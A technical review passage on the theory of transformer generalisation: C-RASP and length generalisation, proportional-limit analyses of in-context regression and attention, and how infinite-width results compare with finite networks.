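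Full parity has no C-RASP program. Neither does a task that looks much easier, deciding whether the last symbol other than e in a string of a's, b's and e's is a b. The answer is yes for abeee and no for baeee. Roughly speaking, counts of a's and b's don't determine which came last, and a local relation spans only a fixed distance, while the run of e's can be arbitrarily long. Sensitivity does not explain why the task should be hard, because in a random string only the last a or b and the e's after it can change the answer, an average of 1.5 tokens. The task is a simple model of flip-flop tasks, in which a transformer has to remember the last value written. According to *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025), the C-RASP theory explains why transformers make persistent errors on flip-flop tasks.

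### Copying with and without repeated tokens

Suppose a transformer has to copy the string c a d b, in which no token occurs twice. For every pair of symbols, a C-RASP program can count how often the second has directly followed the first. After the transformer has written a, the count for "a then d" is 1 and the counts for all other pairs that start with a are 0, so the next token must be d. The same marker precedes the original and the copy, so the program can find the first token in the same way. The program's only positional operation is looking at the previous position, and a transformer can implement the whole program as an induction head.

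This method fails when tokens repeat. In the string a b a a b, either a or b can follow an a. Looking at the last two or three tokens instead of one helps only on shorter strings, because a local relation has a fixed range and repeated passages eventually exceed it as strings get longer. A random string of T bits typically contains repeated passages of about 2 log₂ T bits, which is 11 bits for T = 50 and 20 for T = 1,000.

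Huang and colleagues prove that no other method of copying works either. Let the first half of the input be a string of m bits and the second half its copy. Because positional information is only periodic or local, the tokens in the first half fall into a fixed number of groups, and each later token attends equally to all tokens within a group. The first half therefore affects later predictions only through the size of each group and the sum of its value vectors, which can be written in C log₂ m bits, where C does not depend on m. There are at most m^C such summaries but 2^m strings, so when m is large enough, two different strings must have the same summary. The transformer then makes the same predictions for both and gets at least one of them wrong.

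Binary addition fails for the same reason, because adding zero to a number copies it. Neither result rules out a transformer that does the task at a given length. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* points out that one can construct a transformer that copies strings of any fixed length. But by the theorem, the learner's penalty for copying must keep growing as the strings get longer.

### Experiments on 25 tasks

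Huang and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on lengths of 51 to 100 and 101 to 150. An output counted as correct only if every token in it was right. Eight of the tasks were algorithmic:

| Task | Program without positional operations | Program with periodic or local operations |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of bits | Yes | Yes |
| Majority of letters | Yes | Yes |
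| Sorting distinct numbers | Yes | Yes |
| Three interleaved majorities | None found | Yes |
| Copying, no repeats | No | Yes |
| Copying, repeats allowed | No | No |
| Full parity | No | No |
| Binary addition | No | No |

The other 17 tasks were regular languages from a 2020 benchmark by Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal. A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with finitely many states can recognise. Huang and colleagues found C-RASP programs for 13 of these languages and proved that the other four have none.

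For transformers with learned positional encodings, the theory thus predicted 18 successes and seven failures, and Huang and colleagues report that all 25 results matched. Removing the positional encodings also had the predicted effect. On copying without repeats, accuracy at lengths 101 to 150 was 98.6% with encodings and 4.4% without. On copying only every third token, it was 99.0% with encodings and zero without them, even though the search for good settings was much wider for the transformers without encodings.

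Older measures of complexity were worse at predicting which tasks generalise. One such measure is whether a task belongs to AC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve. Transformers failed to generalise on addition, which is in AC⁰, but succeeded on majority, which is not. Dot-depth, a standard ranking of regular languages, was no better a predictor, since transformers generalised on a language of dot-depth 12 and failed on one of dot-depth 2.

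Huang and colleagues had found that architectures with perfect accuracy on the training lengths could perform differently on longer inputs, so they chose the settings for each task by accuracy on lengths 51 to 100. Only lengths 101 to 150 therefore test the models on lengths that played no part in that choice. For most tasks, they also averaged only over runs that had fitted the training lengths perfectly or nearly so. The successes show that training can find a general solution under good settings, but not how often it does. The failures are more convincing because of this selection, since even the best settings did not produce a general solution.

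*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) repeats the test on regular languages, with training lengths up to 200 and test lengths up to 500. Across random seeds, accuracy stayed high for languages with C-RASP programs and fell steadily with length for the others.

### Gradient training and the idealised learner

The theorem's weakest premise is that ordinary training behaves like the idealised learner. The idealised learner sees every input up to the training length, and there are about 2 × 10¹⁵ binary strings of up to 50 bits. A typical run in the experiments used 30,000 steps of 64 examples each, which covers fewer than two million strings. The idealised learner also almost perfectly minimises a penalty that nobody uses in practice.

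Huang and colleagues reply that ordinary training has some of the same tendencies. With random initial weights, the squared positional product between two positions averages about 1/d, where d is the width. The distance term for one head is therefore about T/d, which stays bounded if the width grows in proportion to the context length T. Training on short inputs gives no reason to increase the products at distances that never occur in those inputs, so they should stay small.

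They also tested this part of the argument directly by using gradient descent to fit only positional encodings and query and key matrices to various functions of two positions. They trained on windows of 50 positions and tested on windows of up to 150. Local functions carried over well at a width of 256, and periodic ones did at a width of 32. Functions that were neither local nor periodic, such as whether the distance between two positions is prime, carried over poorly.

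The assumption about shifted inputs needs separate support. Without it, Huang and colleagues could construct transformers that predict correctly up to length T/2 but fail at length T. In these transformers, one head attends to the previous token early in the context and another does so late in the context, and the two interfere on long inputs. In five small trained transformers, however, nearly all heads had positional products that hardly changed under shifts. One head varied more, but it still attended mainly to the previous token at every offset. The language model GPT-2 Small showed approximately the same behaviour.

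These replies concern positional information and don't show that gradient descent finds the target function at all. For some tasks with C-RASP programs, it almost certainly would not. One example is computing the parity of 50 fixed positions among the last 100 tokens. A C-RASP program can pick out the 50 tokens with local relations and compute their parity with AND and NOT, so the theorem guarantees that the idealised learner succeeds. But any 49 of the 50 tokens are uncorrelated with the answer, so gradient descent has almost no signal to learn from. The experiments are therefore better evidence that C-RASP predicts results on simple tasks than that the idealised learner explains them.

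No one has proved that transformers can never generalise in practice to longer inputs on tasks without a C-RASP program. Addition comes closest to a counterexample, as Huang and colleagues cite work in which special positional encodings and input formats improved its length generalisation. These changes fall outside the theorem because they give the transformer a different task or different positional information. Later work extended C-RASP to C\*-RASP. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes the learning model for C\*-RASP as also allowing the vocabulary to grow. But *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) states that the guarantee still requires either absolute positional encodings or none, so it does not cover the rotary encodings that many language models use.

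### How long the training inputs must be

The theorem establishes that a sufficient length T₀ exists, but not how large it is. In *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, Chen, Ma and Li (2025) study how T₀ depends on the complexity of the target. Their learner tries programs in order of complexity and returns the first one that fits all inputs up to the training length. No other learner can guarantee success from shorter inputs for all targets up to a given complexity. Any learner must get one of two such targets wrong if they agree on every training input. Once every pair disagrees on some training input, the simplest program that fits is the right one.

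The required length thus depends on how long inputs can get before two different programs give different outputs. For machines with c states, inputs of length 2c − 2 are enough. For context-free grammars, no computable formula gives a sufficient length. If one did, a computer could decide whether two grammars generate the same strings by checking all strings up to that length, but this problem is undecidable.

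Chen and colleagues then consider a simple kind of one-layer C-RASP program, which accepts a string of T bits if

a · (number of ones) − b · T − d > 0.

The program accepts an input of T tokens when the number of ones exceeds (bT + d)/a. Majority is the case a = 2, b = 1, d = 0. If a, b and d are whole numbers of size at most q, training inputs of length O(q²) are enough for the task to carry over to longer inputs. For two programs with different ratios b/a, the difference between their thresholds changes by at least 1/q² per added token. After on the order of q² tokens, a whole number lies between the thresholds, and the programs give different answers on strings with that many ones. For a class of two-layer programs with H heads in the first layer, the bound rises to q^O(H), so each extra head can multiply the required length.

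Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, derive a bound for limit transformers themselves. If two one-layer limit transformers differ by at most ε on all inputs up to a certain length N, they differ by at most a constant times ε on inputs of any length. It is enough to take

N = O( max{ 2^(p/γ), L²Δ⁷V⁶τ²/ε² } ).

Here p is the number of bits of precision, γ is the smallest non-zero gap between two possible attention scores, V is the vocabulary size, and L measures the size of the weights. Δ is the period of positional attention, and τ is its range.

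The first term comes from rounding. Because the softmax multiplies scores by log T, a token whose score is γ below the highest has T^(−γ) times the top token's weight. Once T exceeds 2^(p/γ), this factor is below 2^(−p) and rounds to zero. Attention is then a plain average over the top-scoring tokens. The second term comes from replacing a long input with a short one that has nearly the same proportions of tokens in these averages. Each transformer gives nearly the same output on both inputs, so if the two transformers agree on short inputs, they also agree on long ones.

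The bound is far too large to use as a training length. With p = 16 and γ = 1, the first term is 65,536 tokens, and halving γ raises it to 4.3 billion. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, V⁶ alone is about 10²⁸. But the bound only gives a sufficient length, so the length actually needed may be much smaller. Izzo and colleagues use it as a qualitative guide and report that their experiments support its main implication, that more complex tasks need longer training inputs. They also prove a bound for two-layer limit transformers with unlimited precision, and this bound grows with the size of the weights.

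The required length can be very large for deeper programs. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) cites a proof that no computable bound exists for full C-RASP, and a tight exponential bound for a finite-precision version. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) proves that if two fixed-precision multi-layer transformers agree on inputs up to a certain length, they agree on all inputs. It also derives bounds that combine input length with the number of examples. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) points to growing evidence that neither model size nor the number of examples is critical for length generalisation in many cases, so bigger models or more data of the same length may not substitute for longer inputs.

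Without a practical value for T₀, the theorem is hard to test. If a transformer trained on 50 tokens fails on a task that has a C-RASP program, its training inputs may have been too short. If it succeeds at 150 tokens on a task without a program, it may still fail at 1,500. Huang and colleagues therefore tested stronger predictions than their theorem implies, assuming that 50 tokens would be enough for all 18 tasks with programs. Most of those programs are only a few lines long, so the results provide little evidence about whether 50 tokens, or even 50,000, would be enough for a more complicated one.

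## Limits in which data, dimension and context grow together

Some effects depend on the ratio between two sizes, and they disappear from the theory if one of the sizes goes to infinity first. Suppose we want to recover a vector w of d unknown numbers from T measurements, each the exact dot product of w with a known random vector. One method is to choose the shortest vector that agrees with all the measurements. This recovers a fraction T/d of w's squared length on average if T is smaller than d, and all of w otherwise.

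The method always succeeds if the number of measurements T goes to infinity while the number of unknowns d is fixed, and it recovers nothing if d goes to infinity while T is fixed. With 50 measurements of 100 unknowns, it recovers about half, which neither limit predicts. A proportional limit, in which T and d both go to infinity with T/d = 0.5, predicts this correctly.

The proportional limit also removes most of the randomness. For Gaussian measurement vectors, the recovered fraction typically deviates from 0.5 by about 0.07 at d = 100 and by 0.007 at d = 10,000. A formula for the limit can therefore predict the result for a single large system, even though its data are random.

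### Linear regression in context

In-context learning means that a trained model performs a new task from examples in its input, without any change to its weights. In the version for linear regression, the input contains T pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (x_T, y_T) and one further vector x_{T+1}, and the model has to predict y_{T+1}. Each x consists of d random numbers, and

yᵢ = w · xᵢ + noise.

The vector w is the task. It stays the same within one input but can differ between inputs, so the model has to infer it from the T pairs.

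Suppose each pretraining sequence uses one of k task vectors. A model could memorise these k vectors and work out which one applies, or it could learn to do regression for any w. Both methods predict well on the pretraining tasks, but only regression works on a new task. Which method the model learns therefore depends on its inductive bias.

Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, solve this problem for a single layer of attention without the softmax. Apart from a minor term, the layer's prediction simplifies to

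ŷ = x_{T+1} · Γ [ (d/T) Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢ ].

The expression in brackets is a noisy estimate of w, and Γ is a d × d matrix that combines the layer's query, key and value weights. Because the prediction is linear in Γ, pretraining is itself a linear regression with about d² unknowns. This allows an exact calculation, although some steps of the derivation are heuristic and rely on simulations for support.

Lu and colleagues let four sizes go to infinity together:

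| Size | Grows in proportion to | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in each x | d | |
| Example pairs per input, T | d | Each task has d unknown numbers |
| Different pretraining tasks, k | d | The tasks have to cover d directions |
| Pretraining sequences, P | d² | Γ has about d² entries |

With all three ratios equal to 1 and d = 100, the model sees 100 pairs per input, 100 tasks and 10,000 sequences.

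The test error depends strongly on the ratio r = P/d², an effect that other limits would miss. Let σ² be the noise variance, on a scale where w · x has variance 1. For very long contexts and unlimited tasks, the test error is 1 − r + σ²/(1 − r) if r < 1, and σ²r/(r − 1) if r > 1. With σ² = 0.01, the error is 0.52 at r = 0.5, 1.01 at r = 0.99, and 0.02 at r = 2. It is infinite at r = 1, because Γ has just enough entries to fit all the noise in the training set. If P went to infinity first, the error would be σ², with no peak.

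### From memorised tasks to new ones

The equations also show what the layer learns from a limited set of tasks. Let v be the average squared size of the pretraining task vectors along some direction. When P is much larger than d², Γ multiplies the estimate of w along this direction by approximately

v / (v + q), with q = (1 + σ²) d/T.

This has the same form as the learnability of an eigenfunction under a fixed kernel. In the kernel limits, the architecture and the inputs determined the eigenvalues, whereas here the pretraining tasks determine v, so the layer learns its bias about new tasks from data.

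If k is smaller than d, the task vectors leave d − k directions with v = 0, and Γ suppresses these directions. On average, they contain a fraction 1 − k/d of a new random task's squared length, and the layer misses that part.

Lu and colleagues measure this by the gap between the error on new tasks and the error on pretraining tasks. When T/d and P/d² are both very large, with a fixed ratio between them, the gap is

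(1 − k/d) · (1 + σ²/(1 + σ²) · Td/P) if k < d, and 0 if k > d.

For k = d/2, σ² = 0.01 and Td/P = 5, this gives 0.52. A model that always predicted zero would have an error of 1.01, so the layer leaves about half of each new task unlearned. (The February 2025 version of the paper inverts the ratio Td/P, which would give 0.50, but the ratio used here follows from the paper's exact error formulas.) The gap vanishes once there are more tasks than dimensions. At finite T/d the change is gradual, and for large k the gap shrinks in proportion to d/k.

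The factor Td/P grows with T, so longer contexts can increase the error. In directions that no pretraining task uses, the estimate of w contains only noise, which becomes very small as T grows. Fitting labels to such small inputs can produce very large entries in Γ, which cause large errors when a new task uses one of those directions.

The theoretical result therefore depends on the order of the limits. With k = d/2, P = 2d², σ² = 0.01 and a small penalty on large entries of Γ, the error on new tasks is infinite if the penalty goes to zero before T/d goes to infinity. In the opposite order, it is 0.51. Lu and colleagues found that simulations with a tiny penalty and long contexts followed the first result.

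For comparison, they use an ideal memoriser, which averages the k pretraining vectors, weighting each by how probable it makes the examples in the context. No method does better on the pretraining tasks. On a new task, the memoriser can do little better than use the nearest pretraining vectors, so it predicts well only if the number of pretraining tasks is exponential in d.

A linear attention layer cannot compute this weighting, which requires exponentials of the squared errors. The layer's success on new tasks is therefore partly due to its limited expressivity, and the theory cannot show that a network able to memorise would tend not to. This makes tests on full transformers particularly important.

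Lu and colleagues trained several such networks with the Adam optimiser at d = 20, 40 and 80. In all of them, the test error rose and then fell as P increased. The value of P at the peak grew roughly as d to the power 1.87 for linear attention with separate query, key and value matrices, 1.66 for softmax attention alone, and 2.13 and 2.08 for transformers with two and three blocks that included feed-forward layers. The predicted power is 2, so the fit is worst for softmax attention alone, though a fourfold range of d is short for estimating a power.

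In the two-block transformer, the gap between new and pretraining tasks depended mainly on k/d and approached zero somewhat below k/d = 1. This supports the proportional scaling but does not test the threshold exactly, because the experiment used T = d and the sharp threshold requires much longer contexts.

The theory also assumes that inputs are Gaussian with no preferred direction and that training continues on a fixed dataset until the error stops falling. Developers usually train language models on new text at nearly every step, and Lu and colleagues do not expect the error peak to occur in such training.

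### The task-diversity threshold in trained transformers

Lu and colleagues wanted to explain an earlier experiment by Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. The experiment's main model had eight layers, two heads per layer and a width of 128. It received up to 16 pairs with d = 8 and trained for 500,000 steps on a fixed set of tasks, with new inputs and noise at every step.

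With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer behaved like the ideal memoriser. With more, it began to outperform the memoriser on new tasks and approached ridge regression, the best method when any task vector is possible.

Raventós and colleagues then increased the number of training sequences without adding tasks. This moved the transformer towards the memoriser when the number of tasks was below a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵, and towards ridge regression when it was above. The memoriser has the lowest possible pretraining loss, so above the threshold the transformer learned a general method even though a more specialised one would have fitted its training distribution better. This is stronger evidence for an inductive bias than the linear theory provides.

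The threshold was roughly 2¹⁴ tasks for d = 8, 2¹⁵ for d = 16 and 2¹⁶ for d = 32, with a maximum context length of 2d. It grew in proportion to d, as in the theory, but was about 2,000 tasks per dimension rather than the theory's one.

Different definitions explain part of the difference. Lu and colleagues ask when the gap between new and pretraining tasks closes, while Raventós and colleagues ask when more training stops favouring memorisation. The transformer had already begun to outperform the memoriser on new tasks at around eight tasks per dimension.

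The threshold also depends on model size and weight decay. A smaller transformer with four layers and a width of 64 had a threshold between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks at d = 8. Making it deeper or wider raised the threshold, and stronger weight decay lowered it. A formula in k/d alone therefore cannot predict the threshold of a full transformer. A plausible reason is that a larger network can memorise more tasks, whereas the linear layer cannot memorise in this way at any size.

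### Structured tasks and deeper attention

Real tasks are not spread equally over all directions. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) extends the linear theory to pretraining and test tasks with arbitrary, possibly different covariances. The error then depends on how well the two covariances match.

In one example with d = 120, the variance of the pretraining tasks decreased steadily from the first direction to the last. Adding pretraining tasks reduced the error when the test tasks had the same distribution, but could increase it when the test tasks lay in poorly matched directions. Task diversity alone therefore does not determine whether a model will handle new tasks. The best pretraining distribution was not always the test distribution. Letey and colleagues report that their measure of alignment also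 predicts the performance of nonlinear transformers.

*Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) studies models with several layers of linear attention. With d = 32, additional layers helped most when T was close to d. The final loss matched a prediction in which each layer performs one step of gradient descent on the examples in the context. In this theory, stochastic gradient descent needs only on the order of d sequences for pretraining, not d², so the scaling depends on the training procedure as well as the task. *In-context classification* (2026) studies classification by adding a softmax to the output, but keeps the attention linear.

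### Reweighting the routes through the heads

In a proportional limit, training can also change a network's kernel. In a wide network trained on a fixed number of examples, each example has a negligible effect on the kernel. If the number of examples P grows in proportion to the width d, their combined effect stays finite and nonzero.

*Dissecting the Interplay of Attention Paths in a Statistical Mechanics Theory* (Tiberi, Mignacco and colleagues, 2024) studies this effect in a network with D attention layers of H heads each. Information can pass through any head in each layer, so the network has H^D possible routes. For example, two layers of four heads give 16 routes.

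Each route turns an input x into a vector ξ_π(x), which is a sum of its tokens weighted by the attention patterns along route π. The network's kernel is

K(x, x′) = (1/H^D) Σ_{π,π′} U_{ππ′} C_{ππ′}(x, x′),

where C_{ππ′}(x, x′) is the dot product of ξ_π(x) and ξ_π′(x′), divided by the number of entries in a token. The matrix U holds the weight of each pair of routes.

In the Gaussian process limit, with P fixed and d going to infinity, U is the identity matrix. The kernel is then a plain average over routes, each compared only with itself, and a useless route counts as much as a useful one. When P and d grow together, U instead minimises

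L(U) + (1/d) [ log det(K + σ²I) + yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y ],

where K without arguments and y are the kernel matrix and the labels, as in kernel regression. The function L pulls U towards the identity. The bracket is smaller when the kernel makes the training labels more probable, and because it sums over P examples, its influence grows with P/d.

The prediction still has the form of kernel regression, but the kernel now depends on the labels. The labels can therefore change which functions the network learns first, which is impossible with a fixed kernel. This requires at least two routes, because with only one, training could only multiply the whole kernel by a constant, which would leave the average prediction unchanged when σ² = 0.

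Tiberi and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with sequences of 30 noisy tokens that come from two alternating hidden states. The network had to tell whether the state switched with probability 0.3 or 0.7 at each step. It had two layers of two heads, which gave four routes through the network. The researchers designed one route to solve the task and gave the other three random attention weights. Used individually, the designed route reached about 94% accuracy, and the others did no better than chance.

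With 100 training examples and a width of 10 (P/d = 10), training suppressed the two routes that made predictions worse and combined the remaining random route with the good one to cancel noise. At a width of 1,000 (P/d = 0.1), U was close to the identity, the harmful routes kept their weight, and the network did worse than the good route alone.

The network was thus less accurate when it was wider, as in Pleiss and Cunningham's experiments with deep Gaussian processes. But in the theory this effect is due to the ratio P/d, so adding data can have the same effect as reducing the width. A network as wide as GPT-3, with d = 12,288, would have a P/d of about 80 after a million training sequences, and the Gaussian process limit with fixed P would describe it poorly.

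The theory uses a simplified transformer in which every layer computes its attention from the original input, and there are no feed-forward layers or residual connections. Training changes every weight except the query and key weights, so it can strengthen or weaken existing attention patterns but cannot create new ones. If no head attends to the tokens that determine the answer, changing U will not help.

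Tiberi and colleagues tested part of this on image classification. The task was to identify which of two labelled images from different classes a third image matched. They trained all the weights of a network with two layers of four heads by gradient descent on 528,000 examples. They then used the theory to predict U from the trained query and key weights and 600 examples, and compared the prediction with a U computed from the trained network. The two matrices had the same block structure and mostly the same pattern of signs.

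They also used the predicted U to rank the heads. Removing the two lowest-ranked heads, which held 25% of the parameters, hardly reduced accuracy on new classes from the handwritten-character dataset used in training, and slightly improved accuracy on pictures of clothing. The preference for useful routes therefore persists, at least qualitatively, when all the weights are trained in the ordinary way. These tests used the simplified architecture, so they do not show what happens with feed-forward layers.

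### Attending by position or by meaning

In the third case, the query and key weights do learn, and the ratio of data to dimension determines what the head attends to. Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024), in *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, consider one attention head and inputs of only two tokens, each a vector of d Gaussian numbers. The target output is a mixture of the tokens with attention weights

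(1 − ω) · softmax(semantic scores) + ω · A.

The semantic scores depend on the tokens' content, through their projections onto a hidden random direction w*. The matrix A depends only on position, and in the main example it gives each token a weight of 0.6 on itself and 0.4 on the other. The number ω, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the target is positional.

The learner has one trainable vector u with d entries, used as both the query and key weights. The model adds opposite positional encodings, p and −p, to the two tokens. If u points along p, each token has a positive positional score with itself and a negative one with the other token, so the head attends partly by position. If u points along w*, the head attends by content.

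Cui and colleagues let P and d go to infinity with P/d fixed and find that the training loss, which includes a penalty on large weights, has both a positional and a semantic minimum. For a wide range of ω, the positional minimum has the lower loss when P/d is below a threshold α_c, and the semantic minimum does when P/d is above it. The threshold has no simple formula. Cui and colleagues calculate it for each ω by solving equations for both minima and comparing their losses.

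The threshold rises with ω because a more positional target makes the contribution of content harder to detect. The dimension matters because w* could point in any direction in d-dimensional space, so finding it takes a number of examples proportional to d. The positional direction p is already part of the input, so the learner mainly has to find how strongly to use it. We would see only the semantic solution if P went to infinity at fixed d, and only the positional one if d went to infinity at fixed P.

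Cui and colleagues also compared the head with a linear layer that mixes the two tokens using four trainable numbers and cannot respond to content. In the example with ω = 0.3, the linear layer had lower test error while the head relied on position. The head did better only past a second threshold, which was at or above α_c in every setting they tested. The ability to attend by content is therefore a disadvantage until there are enough data to find the right content.

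The finding that positional attention comes first does not contradict the preference that Lavie and colleagues found for functions that ignore token order. In their argument, the penalty for using order grows with the number of positions, and their bound imposes no penalty when there are only two tokens. The encodings p and −p also distinguish the two positions directly. Neither result therefore establishes a general preference for position over content, or the reverse.

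The model's other simplifications include tied, rank-one query and key weights, an identity value matrix, and statistically independent words within a sentence. Cui and colleagues derive corresponding equations for untied weights and correlated tokens, and they show in a separate counting task that positional and semantic solutions can coexist as different minima. These results make it more plausible that other networks have both mechanisms, but they don't establish that the same threshold separates them.

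Simulations at d = 1,000 agreed well with the predicted losses and errors, but only when gradient descent started close to one of the two minima. Starting near the semantic minimum requires knowing w*, the answer the learner is supposed to find. From random weights, gradient descent could reach either minimum or get stuck in another one. The threshold therefore identifies the solution with the lowest loss, which may not be the one ordinary training finds.

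## Whether results for infinite models hold for finite ones

A correct formula for an infinite network can give wrong predictions for a real transformer for several unrelated reasons. The transformer may be too small, or train for longer than the formula allows. It may use an optimiser or layers that the theory does not cover, or its data may lack the symmetry that made the calculation possible. An experiment that changes all of these at once cannot show which one caused a mismatch, and agreement may only mean that two errors cancelled. So it helps to test each assumption separately, starting with size.

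### Why errors often shrink like 1/width

The kernel of a finite network is an average over its d units. It differs from the infinite-width kernel by a random amount of about 1/√d, so the squared difference is about 1/d.

This randomness affects training. Suppose a lazy network learns a single example, and its error after training time t is e^(−Kt), where K is the kernel's value for that example. If K varies between random starts with mean 1 and variance κ/d, then to leading order

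average error ≈ e^(−t) (1 + κt²/2d)

variance of the error ≈ (κ/d) t² e^(−2t).

The variance across networks and the shift in their average error both shrink like 1/d, but averaging many networks removes only the variance. The variance rises until t = 1 and then falls, because every network ends up fitting the example. As a fraction of the remaining error, however, the standard deviation is about t√(κ/d), which keeps growing. For κ = 1 and d = 100, this fraction is 10% at t = 1 and 50% at t = 5.

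Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023), in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*, derive this variance as the lazy case of a theory that also covers feature learning. They checked the theory on 1,000 two-layer networks of width 256, each trained on one example. Squared deviations from the limit shrank in proportion to 1/width, and the variance of the training error rose and then fell as predicted. The variance of the prediction for a test input rose during training and did not return to zero. This test variance matters more for inductive bias, which concerns inputs outside the training set. Stronger feature learning made the variance smaller.

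More data can make the corrections larger. In a two-layer linear network with orthogonal training inputs, Bordelon and Pehlevan found that the variance grows like P/d and that the leading correction becomes inaccurate once P is comparable to d. Randomness also accumulates from layer to layer. In a four-layer linear network, stronger feature learning raised the peak variance of the training error, although the kernels became less noisy relative to their size.

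They also trained six-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and averaged the outputs of eight networks at each width. The averaged narrow networks still learned more slowly than the averaged wide ones. Training speed was a linear function of 1/width for wide networks, but not below a width of about 100.

Calculating these corrections for a deep network is rarely possible, because it requires inverting a matrix whose number of entries grows with the fourth power of both the number of training examples P and the number of training steps. With 1,000 examples and 1,000 steps, the matrix would have on the order of 10²⁴ entries. For transformers, theorists usually have to measure how fast the error shrinks instead.

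### How to read a width sweep

Suppose a theory predicts that the squared difference between a network's outputs and the limit's outputs falls in proportion to 1/H, where H is the number of heads. If the squared difference is 0.04 with 16 heads, it should be about 0.01 with 64. The table compares this prediction with two other outcomes.

| Heads | Falls like 1/H | Falls like 1/√H | Levels off at 0.02 |
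|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 64 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.025 |
| 256 | 0.0025 | 0.010 | 0.021 |

In the last column, the network approaches a limit other than the predicted one as heads are added. With only two sizes and some noise, a plateau is hard to tell from slow convergence, so a sweep needs at least three sizes. How fast the error falls also depends on whether it is squared. Between 16 and 64 heads, the root-mean-square error in the first column falls from 0.2 to 0.1, which is the same result as a fall in mean squared error from 0.04 to 0.01.

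When researchers can't compute the limit, they often compare each network with the widest one they trained, as Bordelon and colleagues did in their sweep over heads. This guarantees some apparent convergence, since the widest network always agrees with itself. Comparing each width with the next one up avoids this problem, but shrinking differences still don't prove that a limit exists. For example, the terms of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … shrink toward zero, yet the sum grows without bound.

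### Agreement across widths

*Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2020) was an early large comparison of fully connected and convolutional networks with their Gaussian process and tangent kernels, mainly on CIFAR-10. The basic networks were trained on squared error with a small learning rate, where the lazy limit should work best.

The kernels were more accurate than fully connected networks with 2,048 units per layer, but averaging the predictions of several networks closed the gap, so most of it came from random variation between runs. However, convolutional networks that averaged over all pixels before the output were more accurate than their kernels, and averaging the predictions of several such networks improved accuracy further.

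Large learning rates and weight decay broke the match between finite networks and the tangent kernel, even at large widths. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, whereas the usual regularisation of a tangent kernel in effect penalises their distance from their initial values. Two networks with the same architecture and data can therefore learn different functions because of a common training setting that the kernel leaves out.

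A fixed kernel also leaves out feature learning. In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) tested whether networks under muP approach a common behaviour as they get wider. They trained residual convolutional networks on CIFAR-5M and ImageNet, and transformers on Wikitext-103 and C4. Across widths, they compared the loss, predictions on individual test items, internal kernels and, for transformers, attention patterns.

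On CIFAR-5M, networks of width 128 stayed close to wider ones for a full pass through the data. Similar agreement required a width of about 512 on ImageNet, over four passes, and about 4,000 on Wikitext-103, over one. The width at which a limit becomes accurate therefore depends on the data as well as the architecture. Widths of this size are common in practice. The networks also agreed on individual predictions and attention patterns, which is much better evidence than matching losses that the limit describes finite networks.

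The transformers had a fixed number of heads, so each head got larger as the width grew. When attention scores are divided by n, as in muP, this leads to the limit in which all heads in a layer learn the same pattern. The experiment therefore supports a limit in width but doesn't test the limit of infinitely many heads.

On the harder tasks, ImageNet and text, narrow networks followed the wide ones at first but fell behind later in training, and the wider the network, the later this happened. After two passes through ImageNet and one through Wikitext-103, the gap in loss shrank as a power of the width, but the exponent differed between tasks and was far from the 1 that a 1/width correction would give. Vyas and colleagues take the good fit of the power laws as evidence that a limit exists, but conclude that small corrections to it don't describe networks late in training.

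Repeating the training data caused other differences between widths. On 200,000 images from CIFAR-5M, gaps in training loss remained at the largest widths, but gaps in test performance almost vanished. On 50,000 images with half the labels wrong, test performance also differed between widths, and some averages of narrow networks beat averages of wider ones.

When networks were trained on new data at every step, averages of several narrow networks performed worse than a single wide network. Vyas and colleagues traced this to the eigenfunctions of the tangent kernel. The eigenvalues hardly depended on width in small lazy networks or in the kernels of trained convolutional networks, but in narrow networks more of the target lay in eigenfunctions with small eigenvalues.

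This can substantially change which functions a network learns quickly, and comparing only the eigenvalues would not reveal it. Suppose the target is a single eigenfunction with eigenvalue 1 at infinite width, but a narrow network's kernel puts 10% of the target's squared norm on an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 0.01. If the squared error of a component with eigenvalue λ decays like e^(−2λt), then at t = 5 the infinite network has less than 0.01% of its initial loss left, while the narrow one still has about 9%.

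### Training time that grows with the model

In most of these limits, the number of training steps stays fixed as the network grows, and Vyas and colleagues restrict their conclusions to this case. But Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) recommended increasing the number of training tokens in proportion to the number of parameters. At a fixed depth, the parameter count grows roughly as the square of the width, so doubling the width means training on about four times as many tokens and, with the same batch size, for about four times as many steps.

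Suppose the gap between a network and its infinite-width limit were proportional to t/d, where t is the number of training steps and d is the width. Doubling the width would halve the gap if t stayed fixed, but would double it if t grew like d². Nobody knows the true formula for large language models, but the example shows why a width sweep with a fixed number of steps cannot establish whether the limit holds when wider networks are also trained for longer. Wider networks stay close to their limit for more steps, but the limit applies to the end of training only if that number of steps grows with width at least as fast as the length of the training run.

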